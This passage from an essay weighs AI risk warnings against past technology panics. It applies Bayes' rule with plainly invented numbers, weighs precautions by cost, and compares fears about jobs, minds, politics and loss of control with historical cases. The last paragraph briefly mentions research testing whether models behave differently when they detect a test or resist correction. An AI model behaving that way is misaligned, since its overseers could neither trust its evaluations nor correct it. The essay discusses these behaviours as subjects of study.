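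Edison's warnings about alternating current can be read as expertise or as commercial rivalry. He knew as much about electricity as anyone and was right that alternating current could kill, but he greatly exaggerated the danger of a rival's product. AI executives are warning about their own product, which is hard to explain by simple rivalry. Some people who warn about AI have left the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee whose warning Dawson discusses in *Who's Afraid of AI?* Leaving weakens the financial motive but may not remove it, since former employees can still own shares.

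Motives matter on the other side too. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, pointed out that Andreessen's investment firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he announced that AI would save the world. But disqualifying everyone with an interest in the outcome would exclude many of the best-informed people on both sides. It is better to ask how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false.

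### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × R

R is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger isn't real. Suppose a person starts with odds of 1 to 20 that some AI system is seriously dangerous, a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method, not to estimate the risk from AI.

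Suppose the builders would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. R is then 3, the odds become 3 to 20, and the probability rises to 13%. Now suppose they like the publicity and would give the warning 75% of the time even if there were no danger. R is then 1.2, and the probability rises only to 5.7%.

| R | Odds after the warning | Probability | Loss at which the precaution is worth its cost |
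|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the warning is uninformative) | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 42 times the cost |
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 20 | 5.7% | 35 times the cost |
| 3 | 3 to 20 | 13.0% | 15 times the cost |

The first row is Andreessen's argument. If people panic about every new technology, whether or not it is dangerous, R is 1 and the panic should neither raise nor lower the probability. To argue for a lower starting probability, he would have to show that dangerous technologies are rare, which is a different claim and depends on the choice of reference class.

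Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent warnings, each with an R of 3, would raise the probability to 31%, but warnings from executives who read the same research and attend the same conferences are not independent.

The last column takes into account the size of the loss, for a precaution that halves the chance of disaster. The precaution is worthwhile when the loss multiplied by half the probability of disaster is greater than the cost. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking when R is 3 but not when R is 1.2, so the decision depends heavily on how far the person trusts the warning. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking in every row. The larger the possible loss, the less the argument about past false alarms affects the decision.

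Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost anything, since a large enough loss outweighs any cost. Andreessen objects to people who use a danger that nobody can rule out to argue for air strikes on data centres. One answer is that a precaution can itself cause a disaster, as air strikes might if they led to war. Another is that a precaution must reduce the risk enough to be worth its cost. If it cut the chance of disaster by only one hundredth, the loss would have to be about 770 times the cost to justify it, even with an R of 3. The cost should also include any deaths that delay may cause if AI would have found new medicines sooner.

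### Jobs, minds, politics and loss of control

Michael Lind regards fear of extinction from AI as a panic, and Luccioni and LaCroix blame companies for that fear. All three agree that "AI" covers too many things to judge at once. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses this to argue that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each use separately. The breadth of the term is also a reason to compare each kind of warning with past cases of the same kind.

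| Warning | Closest past cases | How strongly they bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes people's jobs | Weavers, telephone operators, the automation debate of the 1960s | Strongly, as long as new work still needs people |
| AI weakens minds or replaces friends | Television, the early internet, Facebook | Moderately |
| AI distorts politics | Television and voting, online censorship and surveillance, the deepfakes of 2024 | Strongly for surveillance, moderately for elections |
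| People lose control of AI | None close; nuclear weapons and horses are distant comparisons | Weakly |

Past cases suggest that total employment will recover if AI eliminates jobs, but that many of the displaced workers will not. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the damage will correct itself without government help. When telephone operators' jobs disappeared, the damage corrected itself for young women entering work, but not for many existing operators. Andreessen expects the same recovery even if AI could do all existing work, because falling prices would create demand for new industries that would hire people. But the hand spinners found work as weavers because no machine could yet weave cheaply. If AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, the past would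 be a much worse guide.

Kallel and El Louadi give a similar reason why old fears about technology's effect on minds may not be a good guide to AI. Writing and printing stored and spread the results of people's thinking, while AI can do some of the thinking. They were responding to a model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, in which people who work through a problem also add a little to what everyone knows. In the model, an AI that supplies the answer removes the need for that work, and shared knowledge can collapse if people cut their effort sharply. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But some of those programmers may have been reasoning just as hard in private, and nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort.

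Evidence of any kind will settle less about AI companions, because some of the disagreement is about values. Koçak and colleagues compare Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial friend is the same kind of good as human company, but he does not dispute Kuyda's figures showing that users feel less lonely.

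The record of political forecasts is mixed. Winner and Agre forecast surveillance well by asking which organisations would buy computers and what they already wanted, and the same questions can be asked about AI. Fears about persuasion have been less accurate, since no one could identify an election result that deepfakes changed in 2024. But that was one year, with weaker tools than people have now, so it should only slightly lower the probability that AI persuasion will change elections.

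History helps little in judging the risk of losing control of AI, beyond giving a reason to distrust confident predictions of when it will happen. Andreessen's main reply to this warning is about AI itself rather than history. He says that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will, and he asks what observation could prove the worriers wrong. Researchers can partly answer him by testing, for instance, whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test or resists when people try to correct it. The results should change a person's estimate of the risk much more than historical cases such as the weavers.
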